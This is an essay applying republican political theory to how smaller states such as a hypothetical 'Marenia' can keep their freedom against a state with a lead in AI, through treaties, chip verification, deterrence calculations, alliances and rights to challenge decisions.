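Rost begins with institutions where the gap in ability is real but limited. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators and their staff economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers about their decisions, and appoint new bankers. These checks are largely independent of one another, so a bank that is secretive about its reasoning may still have to answer to a committee that can replace its leadership.

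Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a narrow mandate in government. Human institutions can suspend it and must periodically renew its authority, and the system sincerely tries to do its job. Rost applies six criteria and finds structural failures on four: legitimacy, non-domination, limits on the system's scope, and resilience when something goes wrong. The checks that worked on the central bank are no longer independent of one another, because they all require overseers who can evaluate the system's work themselves. Once the overseers lose that ability, they cannot follow the system's reasons, assess its results or tell when to punish it.

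Rost writes about machines that govern people, so the argument doesn't directly apply to dealings between human governments. A Marenian lawyer can understand a foreign export law as well as anyone. But suppose the superior power cuts off Marenia's tax office because its best model has flagged the office's servers as controlled by an intruder. Marenia may be unable to tell whether the warning is sincere or a pretext.

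What Marenia can do about it depends on whether the model's reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, a distinction Rost draws. Reasoning is opaque if overseers lack the access or tools to examine it, and incomprehensible if no human could follow it even with full access. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, even though its developer kept its workings secret. The program was opaque, but it was a simple statistical model that experts could have understood. If the reasoning behind the warning about Marenia's tax office is merely opaque, disclosing the evidence would let Marenia's experts check the warning. If even the superior power's own experts cannot follow the model, disclosure won't help much.

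Rost thinks incomprehensibility calls for new political theory because better institutions cannot fix it. That may be too pessimistic about affected states, which can use their own AI. Checking evidence is often easier than finding it, and Rost acknowledges research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models. Marenia may only need a model that can test whether the evidence is sound, even if that model could not have detected the intruder.

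### Stronger than any citizen

Ordinary democracies suggest that a power can be greatly superior and still be controlled. A modern state has an army, police and prisons, and no citizen acting alone could defeat it. Republican theorists nevertheless think that citizens can control it and be free.

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) describes two levels of control. People campaign, vote and go to court, and they are also ready to resist if the government abandons the democratic rules. This readiness depends on a shared expectation that others will back the first protesters, and on civic groups that can organize protesters. Lovett and Pettit admit that this readiness may be missing where the authorities intimidate people or where people don't care about politics.

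The analogy with states has a serious weakness. Citizens staff their state as soldiers, judges and tax clerks, and they pay its taxes, so it loses strength when enough of them resist. Affected states do not staff the superior power. If every civil servant in Marenia went on strike, the superior power would hardly be affected. Marenians also cannot vote in its elections. Its voters and judges may sometimes take Marenia's side, but Marenia would then depend on the goodwill of a different group of foreigners. Lovett and Pettit don't address this problem, because they set aside the possibility that international institutions might control states.

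Affected states could partly offset this weakness by staffing the machinery that matters to them. For example, Marenia could protect its hospitals by having its citizens work as engineers whose codes are necessary for a shutdown, even if none of them served in the superior power's army. Supplying something that the superior power cannot quickly replace would have a similar effect.

### Leading states that bind themselves

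The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a different reason for optimism. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that has just won a major war can gain more from restraint than from dominating everyone else. It can join institutions that restrict how it uses its power and give weaker states a regular say. In return, the weaker states accept an order that suits the leader. The leader then doesn't have to coerce them constantly, and the order may survive after it loses its lead. One of his main examples is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and other institutions.

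Rost describes a much older example, the Roman dictatorship. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the institution worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, the community expected him to step down, and he would face consequences if he didn't.

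Self-binding makes other states free only if the leader cannot undo it at will. The US order of June 2026 is discouraging because decades of shared institutions had not given allied governments even a right to be notified. The consent of weaker states can also make a leader look more restrained than it is. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, which uses republican theory to classify leading states, warns that calling them benevolent because others largely consent to their leadership risks downplaying how coercive they are.

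In Ikenberry's account, one of the main reasons a leading state accepts limits is that it expects its advantage to shrink and wants to secure a favorable order first. An AI leader may also lack this motive, since according to the dominance doctrine it can expect its lead to keep growing. Such a state has little reason to make concessions to win the cooperation of countries it expects not to need. Affected states are therefore likely to get better terms while the leader still doubts that its lead will last.

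### Coalitions that might form

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) raises a more general objection, which would apply even if all states were equally strong. Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master alone is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. If one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave is at the mercy of each kind master, because either could have a change of heart. Simpson argues that even if all three are kind, they still dominate the slave. Interference would then require two changes of heart instead of one, but the slave still has reason to flatter the masters, and only their own wills restrain them.

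Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position, because some group could always gang up on them. The state can protect people from such groups, but then somebody has to control the state. Pettit says the people do this through their power to act together. Simpson replies that if they can act together against a government, they can also act together against any individual, and so they dominate each individual. If they lack this power, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

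The same problem arises between states, because a coalition strong enough to restrain a superior AI power could probably also ruin Marenia.

Lovett and Pettit answer that a group can dominate someone only if it is already in a position to act together, an idea close to Lovett's "latent team." Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbors could overpower her, but even two who want to cannot attack together until each knows the other is willing and they share a plan, such as a time and place. Asking around for an accomplice is risky, so random pairs of neighbors do not dominate her.

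Lovett and Pettit call a group that already has the shared awareness and the plan a "capable team". Such a group dominates people even if it never acts. In their example, the white customers of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all know that if one of them orders a Black visitor to leave, the others will help enforce the order. They argue that a people can be a capable team against an abusive government without being one against a random citizen, because the norms that make people defend the constitution should also make them oppose anyone who tries to raise a mob.

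This reply is less reassuring between states. There are few governments, their diplomats talk constantly, and proposing sanctions to an ally is much less risky than proposing a mugging to a neighbor. *Domination and enforcement* also doubts that popular power is so selective. A people organized to resist bad government will still be organized if its idea of good government changes, and it might then turn on a minority. Similarly, forty states with a rehearsed plan to cut off supplies to any AI power that breaks a treaty could use it against Marenia if they later decided that Marenia's tax laws threatened the treaty. They could reduce this danger by restricting the plan to parts that only builders of frontier models need. Marenia doesn't buy those parts, so an embargo on them would not hurt it.

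*Domination and enforcement* suggests another answer to Simpson: only asymmetrical domination is objectionable. If all members of a group are equally exposed to one another, none has inferior standing. This answer could rescue republican freedom among equals, but it doesn't excuse a superior AI power, since its relations with other states are asymmetrical by definition.

If Simpson's objection succeeds, it counts just as much against a world of equal states, so it gives no special reason to despair of controlling a superior AI power. *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen, 2023) concludes more cautiously that republican freedom might be possible, but that its protection requirement is too vague for a definitive verdict. Assessors can make this requirement less vague for a particular service by comparing how quickly a remedy works with how long the service can cope without it.

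### A kind strong power and a hostile weak one

Simpson's puzzle arises because republicans count a power to interfere even if nobody is likely to use it. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that only the probability of interference matters. On this view, as Carter and Shnayderman (2018) explain in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, a person is less free to do something the more likely others would be to prevent it if the person attempted it.

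This view can explain much of what worries republicans. A slave who escapes punishment only by flattering the master is not free both to speak his mind and to go where he likes, because doing both would probably bring punishment. But Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone and instead lives alone, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant's power does not reduce anyone's freedom. Goldwater points out that Carter and Kramer accept that, on this view, the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely interference is, though Pettit does not accept this.

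Lovett and Pettit want non-interference to be as probable as possible in every scenario where a stronger party might turn hostile, however improbable the scenario is. They therefore look at how likely a hostile power would be to succeed. Carter and Kramer would multiply that likelihood by the chance that the power becomes hostile.

The two approaches can rank the same powers differently. Suppose Marenia deals with a kind strong power and a hostile weak one, with these hypothetical figures for the coming year:

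| | Kind strong power | Hostile weak power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wants to interfere | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that it succeeds if it wants to | 95% | 5% |
| Overall chance of interference | 0.95% | 4.5% |

On the probability view, the weak power threatens Marenia's freedom more, because it is nearly five times as likely to interfere. Republicans consider the strong power much worse, because almost nothing would stop it if it turned hostile.

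The ranking on the probability view depends heavily on the estimate that the strong power has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile. If that chance were 5 percent, its overall chance of interfering would be 4.75 percent, and the ranking would flip. Nobody can forecast another country's politics that precisely. The 95 percent chance that it would interfere if hostile is easier to check, because it depends on things like who holds the switch and how long the backups last.

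The figures also depend on what Marenia does. Suppose it wants to tax foreign AI companies, and the tax would raise the strong power's chance of turning hostile to 40 percent. The chance of interference would then be 38 percent, so on the probability view too, the strong power would be the main threat to Marenia's freedom to pass the tax. A superior AI power with interests around the world is not a gentle giant, so the two views will probably agree about many of the choices that power cares about.

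The probability view and the republican view still differ on remedies. Good diplomacy might halve the strong power's chance of turning hostile, which would cut the overall chance of interference from 0.95 to about 0.48 percent. A backup system that reduced a hostile power's chance of success from 95 to 10 percent would cut the overall chance to 0.1 percent. Both remedies make Marenia freer on the probability view, but only the backup does on the republican view.

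This disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. According to Carter and Shnayderman, Kramer thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is typically to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) says his and Kramer's criticism was about the meaning of freedom, not whether republican policies are acceptable. Someone designing an arrangement for Marenia could therefore agree with either side and still start with the backup.

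### Where outside control stops

A lead in AI rules out freedom for other states once they can no longer hold the leader to agreed limits. To enforce those limits, they must be able to detect violations without relying on the leader's word, and to make violations too damaging to the leader or too difficult. If they lose either ability, only the leader's own will keeps it within the limits.

Weaker states can become unable to detect violations in one area long before they do in others. Marenia knows within minutes if the model its hospitals use stops working. It has much more difficulty knowing whether a skilled foreign agency has been searching its networks, and some small states have probably never been able to tell. A promise not to search their networks doesn't make those states free, even if the superior power's lead is modest in every other respect.

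Other states' ability to make violations costly depends on how much the superior power still needs from them. Suppose they could together cost it $50 billion by withholding memory chips and closing their markets, and that it would gain $20 billion by violating a treaty and forcing them to change their tax laws. Doing so would leave it $30 billion worse off. But if it then builds its own memory factories, the others might be able to cost it only $10 billion, and the treaty would no longer restrain it, even though neither the treaty nor the government had changed. Its lead on AI benchmarks might not have changed either, so assessors should track how much the power depends on other states as well as the capability gap.

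A state with a decisive strategic advantage could neutralize any response, so other states could no longer enforce limits on it. Limits from an earlier treaty might survive, but only as long as the leader wanted to keep them. Neither the United States nor China appears to be that far ahead today. For affected states to stay free, their agreements with a superior AI power have to keep it from gaining such an advantage.

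## Limits on use that others can enforce

A superior AI power may sincerely promise never to use its AI to coerce another state, but later find that it would benefit from breaking the promise, after other states have already given something up in return. Political scientists call this the credible-commitment problem. A promise is not credible if its maker will have reason to break it and nobody can punish the breach. Aschenbrenner's offer to America's adversaries has this flaw, since they would accept limits on their own AI and then depend on the winner's word. Solving the problem requires putting something in place beforehand that changes what the promisor can do later, or what it would lose by breaking the promise.

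### What makes a limit count

Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, imagines a community that works in the fields and returns every evening to a fortified building. The only door locks automatically, and an operator in an impenetrable office upstairs can open it. The operator does so for everyone, every day, but still dominates the residents, like the kindly master. Smith then adds a teleporter that lets the community replace the operator after a vote. The residents are now much freer, although someone upstairs still controls the door.

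The teleporter works regardless of what its operator wants. A limit on a superior AI power likewise needs an enforcer that can act regardless of what that power wants. The enforcer also needs a definition of prohibited use and a way to detect breaches.

A promise "not to misuse AI against other countries" does not prohibit any specific act. A ban on suspending Marenia's models to make it change its laws is better, but Marenia would have to prove that motive. It would be easier to enforce a rule against suspending any listed hospital service on less than fourteen months' notice, which is how long Marenia needs to replace the model. The treaty should also ban more than cut-offs. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it has less self-destructive means than ordering its most profitable companies to stop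 serving them. If so, a treaty that banned only cut-offs would still allow the more likely methods, such as surcharges and delayed security updates.

### Declarations and the Manchester Compact

A declaration is a public statement of principles that has no legal force but still has some value. Pettit points out that a state that avows a goal invites others to rely on its words and exposes itself to complaint if it fails to live up to them. Most states claim to want a world of equally free peoples, and one that openly flouts this aim can lose esteem and, with it, influence. If the superior power turned hostile, any government could complain publicly within hours and with little effort. But embarrassment would be the only restraint, and a hostile government may not mind being embarrassed.

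Failure tends to show first in an agreement's wording. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which had 28 signatories, focused on AI safety and equitable access. According to MeriTalk, the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stresses security and "industry-led voluntary measures", which is close to the Trump administration's position. An agreement that depends on the strongest signatory's goodwill will probably drift toward what that signatory already wanted to do.

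The Manchester Compact, which the British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed in November 2026, would start out as something similar. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
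- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The proposal does not yet have an enforcer or a penalty. If each government applied the guardrails to companies on its own territory, the United States and China would police nearly all frontier developers, with no one overseeing those two governments. Britain can offer other countries its AI Security Institute's expertise, but it has asked the companies for transparency and has no dedicated AI law to require it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces such a law.

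Marenia would be exposed even if everybody complied with the guardrails, which mainly address the danger that humans lose control of AI. A superior power whose officials had perfect control of their models could still use them against Marenia. The Compact could become useful to affected states if its incident reports and expert checks also covered the use of AI against other governments, because they would then help detect such use.

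Anything stronger looks unlikely. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the United States as rejecting global governance in favor of "real AI sovereignty". If the final text lets developers choose the experts who check them, that would be an early sign of failure.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. The companies set up internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and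 an independent board committee oversees everyone involved.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

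A company's board could enforce the accord by dismissing managers who ignored the controls. The White House could apply pressure or ask Congress for a law, which the accord mentions as a possibility. No foreign government has any part in the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks treats its goal as already achieved.

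The accord also does not address what the American government may do with AI, and a government order cut off allied users in June. Under the accord's one clause about harm to outsiders, companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in *unintended* ways. The clause would not cover an American agency that deliberately used a model to break into the Marenian tax office.

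If a company's leaders turned hostile to Marenia, the main obstacle would be a committee of the company's own board, which Marenia could not convene. The accord would do nothing to stop the American government if it turned hostile. A missed deadline would be easy to notice in January, but a shallow audit would be much harder to spot, especially if outsiders never see the results.

The accord may still help affected states indirectly. Companies that build monitoring systems and keep records for an auditor will find it easier to comply with a later law and have fewer grounds for calling it impractical.

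### Statutes and treaties

A domestic statute can bind the government as well as the companies. For example, the superior power's legislature could forbid officials to suspend a listed foreign public service without fourteen months' notice, and let the company that runs the service challenge a suspension order in court. A hostile president would then have to contend with judges and with companies that have revenue to protect.

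A hostile legislature could repeal the statute, but it would have to do so in public. A statute can also fail quietly, through emergency exceptions, secret orders, or judges who accept any claim that national security is at stake. An assessor should count the waivers each year and look at who received them. The notice rule has become a formality if, for example, the government has waived it eleven times and a court has refused a waiver only once.

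Under a treaty, the superior power can no longer amend the limit on its own. If it breaches the treaty, the other parties also have a legal ground for responding, whereas without one they might look like the aggressors. Affected states would have to accept limits of their own in exchange, but Pettit does not regard this as a loss of freedom, since a state that opts into a covenant endorses its constraints.

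The weak point of a treaty is usually its withdrawal clause. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Russian missile defenses for three decades. It lawfully withdrew six months later. On the hypothetical figures in Marenia's inventory, replacing the model would take more than six months in each of its three services, and two years in the slowest case. A treaty that protected all three would need a withdrawal period of at least two years, with the limits in force throughout.

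A tribunal can rule that a state has breached a treaty, but without a world police force, the other parties have to enforce the ruling. Smith examines a Kantian league, John Rawls's Society of Peoples, a world state and networks of governance bodies. He concludes that each would either leave domination in place or be impossible to reach without damaging the just relations that citizens of legitimate states already have, and he thinks new institutions will require revolutionary action. A treaty on a short list of AI uses requires much less of its members than a world state does, so states may be able to reach one without that damage. It can end domination only if the parties can detect and punish breaches.

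Signs that the treaty was failing would probably appear well before any withdrawal. The superior power might delay appointing inspectors or reinterpret a definition. Worse, affected states might stop filing complaints. A year without complaints can mean that nobody broke the treaty or that states were afraid to report violations. An assessor can tell which only by comparing the complaint record with an independent record of outages and intrusions.

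### Checking chips and data centers

Technical verification is meant to detect breaches without relying on the superior power's word. Most proposals start with chips, because frontier AI needs very large numbers of them, few factories can make them, and the data centers that house them are hard to hide.

Counting chips lets inspectors estimate how much computation a data center could have done. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ten thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, so inspectors who visited every three months would have several chances to notice the run. With 200,000 chips, the run would take about two weeks and could fall between two visits. As data centers grow, continuous monitoring has to replace periodic inspection.

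In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how the chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare their snapshots with the developer's declared training record. If a country secretly used 1 percent of its million chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them.

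The uses that threaten Marenia need far fewer chips than training does. If an agency ran an intrusion on 100 of the million chips, the same sample would have only about a 3 percent chance of including one of them. Even if it did, the inspectors would have to work out that the chip was being used to attack a tax office and not to test its own government's defenses. Verification is therefore much better suited to limits on building powerful models than to limits on how a government uses the ones it has.

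One exception is tampering with a model that Marenia already rents. Both sides could deposit a digital fingerprint of the agreed version, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. Every hour, a device that Marenian engineers helped to design could compare the running model's fingerprint with the deposited one. This would detect an altered or replaced model, but not a flaw that the supplier had built into the agreed version.

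Research has moved from such sketches toward whole systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, from security features inside the chips and monitoring devices attached to them to whistleblower programs. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But some of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested, and Baker and colleagues warn that it would need safeguards against abuse. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to enforce agreed rules on the chip's use. International standards are less advanced. The British AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new ones for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

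The verification tools nearest to practical use help a superior power monitor other states, but don't help those states monitor it. In May 2025, American senators introduced a bill to require location checks on exported advanced chips. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. This helps Washington catch smugglers and shows it where other countries keep their chips, but those countries learn nothing about the chips in Virginia or Texas. Verification limits a superior power only if other states can also check its data centers.

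If the superior power turned hostile, it could expel the inspectors and unplug the devices. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterward. Such a move is at least easy to notice, and a treaty can define any blocked inspection as a breach in itself. Secure processors could offer stronger protection if changing their rules required digital signatures from several governments, because the chips would then block forbidden tasks without relying on punishment. The superior power could still build chips without these processors, but that would take time, and other states might notice.

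### When a breach does not pay

Most limits ultimately depend on what others will do after a breach. A simple inequality gives the condition under which a superior power that cares only about costs and benefits will comply:

*chance of detection × chance of enforcement once detected × penalty > gain from the breach*

Suppose a treaty forbids cutting off public services to force policy changes, and other states have agreed to respond to a breach with trade restrictions that would cost the superior power $50 billion. The table shows the result for three hypothetical cases.

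| | Cut-off, modest lead | Cut-off, larger lead | Secret intrusion, modest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Chance of enforcement once detected | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Penalty | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected penalty | $28.5 billion | $14.3 billion | $2 billion |
| Gain from the breach | $20 billion | $35 billion | $5 billion |
| Does the breach pay? | No | Yes | Yes |

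The treaty is the same in the first two columns. A larger lead raises the gain because more hospitals, banks and ministries abroad depend on the superior power's models, so it can extract more by threatening to withdraw them. A larger lead also makes enforcement less likely, because the states that would have to impose the penalty depend on those models too and may fear being cut off next. To deter the cut-off again, these states would have to raise the penalty to about $123 billion, even though they have become less willing to impose one.

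Secret intrusions are a separate problem because even a modest gain outweighs a penalty that is almost never imposed. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent would deter such an intrusion without any change in the penalty. Marenia may therefore deter more intrusions by spending money on monitoring its own networks than by seeking a harsher treaty.

Other states may also be unwilling to impose a very large penalty for a small breach. Suppose the superior power holds back a hospital software update until Marenia drops a minor tax, and gains $1 billion. If the only agreed response is the full $50 billion penalty, the other states might impose it 2 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of $0.95 billion, slightly less than the gain. If they instead imposed a $5 billion tariff half the time, the expected penalty would be about $2.4 billion, enough to deter the breach. A treaty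 therefore needs penalties scaled to the size of the breach. Otherwise, a superior power can commit a long series of small breaches that nobody thinks are worth a trade war.

Governments do respond to consequences of this kind. Reiners notes that the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia chips for China in 2025 because it reasoned that tighter controls would hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. The existence of another supplier was enough to bring about this change without anyone organizing a penalty.

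Deterrence is still weaker than control, mainly because the gain from a cut-off depends partly on what the superior power's leaders want. The present government might value a cut-off at $20 billion, but a successor that wanted to humiliate Marenia might value it at $40 billion and readily accept an expected penalty of $28.5 billion. Anyone applying the change-of-will question should therefore use the value a hostile government would place on the gain. No finite penalty deters every possible government, so the inequality can show only how hostile a government would have to be before the limit failed.

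A penalty also comes too late to keep Marenia's hospitals open. They can cope for ten days without the model, but trade restrictions might take a year to hurt the superior power. Deterrence does weaken that power's hold over Marenia, but to gain a say in how the superior power uses its AI, Marenia must also help write the limits and decide when to enforce them.

### Threatening a rival's AI projects

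Trade penalties seem unable to deter a state that expects a decisive strategic advantage, because the gain would far outweigh any penalty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that another deterrent already exists. A state that sought sole control of the most powerful AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and then possibly by open attack.

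A threat by rivals to ruin a project lowers its expected gain. For example, a $500 billion project might yield an advantage worth $10 trillion. If rivals would ruin it 99 times out of 100, its expected return falls to $100 billion, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth starting. The argument is coherent, and it applies before the leader becomes too strong to stop, which is when deterrence has to work.

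The threat of sabotage has serious defects, though, as a way of freeing affected states. Only a few countries could carry it out, so Marenia would depend on one great power's willingness to restrain another. Marenia would also be among the first victims, because its hospitals run on models in the data centers the rivals would attack. Pettit excludes military and economic interference with other peoples from the sovereign liberties, "except perhaps by way of retaliation for previous offences". Sabotage to prevent an advantage comes before any offence, so it would not fall under that exception. A government that could destroy another's data centers whenever it found the other's progress alarming would itself hold an arbitrary power.

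### Alliances and chokepoints

Pettit's main remedy is for weaker states to form alliances. He recommends this even where international bodies exist, because stronger states may have undue influence over those bodies. An alliance could write the limits with the superior power, watch for breaches and impose the penalties. It might also come closer to the equal power that Wood thinks individual states could never achieve.

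Joint enforcement is hard because each member would rather leave it to the others. Suppose twenty states plan an embargo that has a 60 percent chance of stopping a breach, and that success is worth $4 billion to each of them because it protects them from similar treatment later. Taking part costs each state $500 million. If all twenty take part, each gets an expected benefit of $2.4 billion, well above its cost. But if one state stays out, the chance of success falls only to 58 percent. That state loses $80 million in expected benefit and saves $500 million. Every member can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, there is no embargo.

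A superior power can make this worse by offering favorable terms to the first member to break ranks. The members could protect themselves by paying deposits in advance. If each forfeited a $450 million deposit for staying out of an agreed embargo, staying out would cost $530 million, compared with $500 million for taking part. Taking part would then be cheaper, provided that an independent trustee holds the deposits somewhere the superior power cannot freeze them.

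Fewer states have to cooperate to enforce a limit if they control a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers can provide. The best-known example is lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that factories use for the most advanced chips, so in principle one government could restrict them.

The leverage is hard to use. Most of the factories that make chips for American AI companies are in Taiwan, so a Dutch embargo would hurt Taiwan first. ASML's machines contain American parts, which Washington could withhold in return. Chips already in data centers would keep running, so an embargo on new machines could take years to have much effect. It may deter a long campaign of coercion, but it would not get Marenia's cyber defense center running again within twelve hours.

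Critical minerals, such as the rare earths used in magnets and electronics, are an even less convenient source of leverage over the United States. China dominates their supply, so an affected state that used them would be relying on the other superior AI power. The United States is also working to end its dependence on Chinese minerals. Reiners describes the US Pax Silica initiative as an attempt to build a Western supply chain for AI, and says that Washington needs European support to break China's dominance of mineral supply.

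Europe's experience with Pax Silica shows how hard it is to turn such leverage into an enforceable limit. The European Union joined in late June 2026, after informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for instance on ASML's machines. It thus kept control of the lithography chokepoint. But Roberto Viola, its most senior digital policy official, did not get even an informal guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and models, which was his top request. Europe gave up something the United States wanted before getting what it most needed in return, which left it exposed to the credible-commitment problem.

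The EU and Canada now plan a broad partnership. According to Reiners, they want more bargaining power and are exploring alternatives to American AI technology. The partnership could become the core of an enforcing alliance, since Europe has lithography and a large market, and Canada has minerals. So far it lacks what such an alliance needs, such as a list of prohibited uses or an obligation to respond when a superior power breaches a limit against either partner. If the partners added these, a first sign of failure would be one partner treating a breach against the other as the other's problem.

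Reiners wants the United States to end the dispute by guaranteeing access. That would suit both sides, and he makes a good case that American companies would benefit. But if the United States alone could interpret and revoke the guarantee, Europe would be in the same position as in June. The guarantee would count as a limit on the United States if breaking it automatically released Europe from its Pax Silica commitments, because Europe could then penalize the United States without first persuading anyone.

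An alliance that enforces limits on use could also dominate its own members, as Pettit warns. He asks organizations of states to keep to standards that all their members can recognize. Suppose Marenia joins an alliance led by the EU, which has forty-five times Marenia's population. The EU might threaten to deny Marenia the alliance's protection unless Marenia adopted European rules on hospital data. Marenia would then have to placate the EU as well as the superior AI power.

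The deposits make this danger worse because the alliance holds small members' money. Restricting the embargo to frontier developers' parts would not protect Marenia from exclusion or fines. Marenia would need the treaty to define the grounds for these penalties in advance and to require approval by a majority of the smaller members as well as a majority of all members. It should also be able to leave at short notice and recover its deposit, except during an embargo.

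## Rights of affected states to challenge decisions

Many harmful decisions don't clearly breach any limit. A treaty might forbid the superior power from cutting off Marenia's services for political ends, but allow it to suspend any service that an intruder has taken over. Suppose it suspends the tax office's AI model, citing an intruder on the office's servers, and Marenia can't tell whether this is a pretext. If the intruder is real, it would be unjust for Marenia to respond with an embargo. Marenia needs a means of contestation, a way to challenge the decision before a body that can change it.

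### Why Pettit relies on challenge

Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that people need both elections and a way to challenge decisions in order to control their government. He identifies two mistakes that a government can make. It can overlook a policy that the public's shared reasons support, or adopt one that serves only a majority or a well-connected elite. Elections help to prevent oversights, because candidates compete to find good policies. They are much worse at preventing favoritism, because the majority may have voted for it or insiders may have hidden it. People who suspect favoritism therefore need to be able to challenge a decision before an impartial body, with "some prospect of success".

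Pettit compares voters to authors and challengers to newspaper editors. Editors control an article most visibly when they reject or amend it, but they also share responsibility for the articles they leave alone, since they could have stepped in. Writers who expect objections also censor themselves. A right of challenge could likewise protect Marenia even when it brings no challenge, if officials who draft a suspension have to ask whether it would survive a hearing. The stronger side would then limit itself in advance, as a weaker state does when it is intimidated. This works only if challenges sometimes succeed and the rulings are carried out, because officials would otherwise have no reason to hold back.

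Marenians don't vote in the superior power's elections, so they can challenge its decisions but have no say in making them. A successful challenge could restore the tax office's model, but it couldn't make the superior power look for policies that would help Marenia, such as warning it sooner about new intrusions.

The body that hears a challenge needs a standard to judge by. Pettit's standard is common reasons, the considerations that everyone in a debate accepts as relevant and expects everyone else to accept. A state could defend a decision by citing the need to stop an intruder, but not its annoyance at Marenia's vote in the United Nations. Common reasons often don't settle a dispute, but Pettit thinks they can still support a fair way of settling it, such as a majority vote, an impartial umpire or even a lottery.

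Pettit thinks states can control even the international bodies that could dominate them, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). These bodies have no armies and cannot levy taxes, and their members write their mandates, pay their staff and can demand reasons that all members accept. But a body that relies on its strongest members for money and enforcement can hardly compel them, and Pettit does not expect international bodies to police strong states. They can rule in Marenia's favor, but someone else, such as an alliance, has to enforce the ruling.

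### Six parts to check

A right of challenge has six parts, and an assessor can check each one separately:

1. Standing. Marenia can bring the case itself, without waiting for its supplier to appeal. The allied governments that lost access in June 2026 had no appeal.
2. Notice and reasons. The superior power tells Marenia about the decision and explains it in enough detail for Marenia to answer. "National security" is not enough, but a list of the suspect servers and the times of the suspicious traffic might be.
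3. An independent forum. The superior power cannot choose, dismiss or stop paying the judges on its own.
4. Suspensive effect. The decision waits until the forum has heard the challenge.
5. A remedy. The forum can cancel or change the decision and order compensation. If it can only publish an opinion, Marenia has a hearing and nothing more.
6. Compliance. The loser obeys, or somebody can make it obey.

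If each of the six parts works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six work together only 53 percent of the time. The weakest part usually deserves attention first. Raising one part from 50 to 60 percent improves the overall chance by a fifth, while raising one from 90 to 100 percent improves it by only a ninth.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mined Nicaraguan harbors. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 and promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes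 with Central American states, effective immediately.

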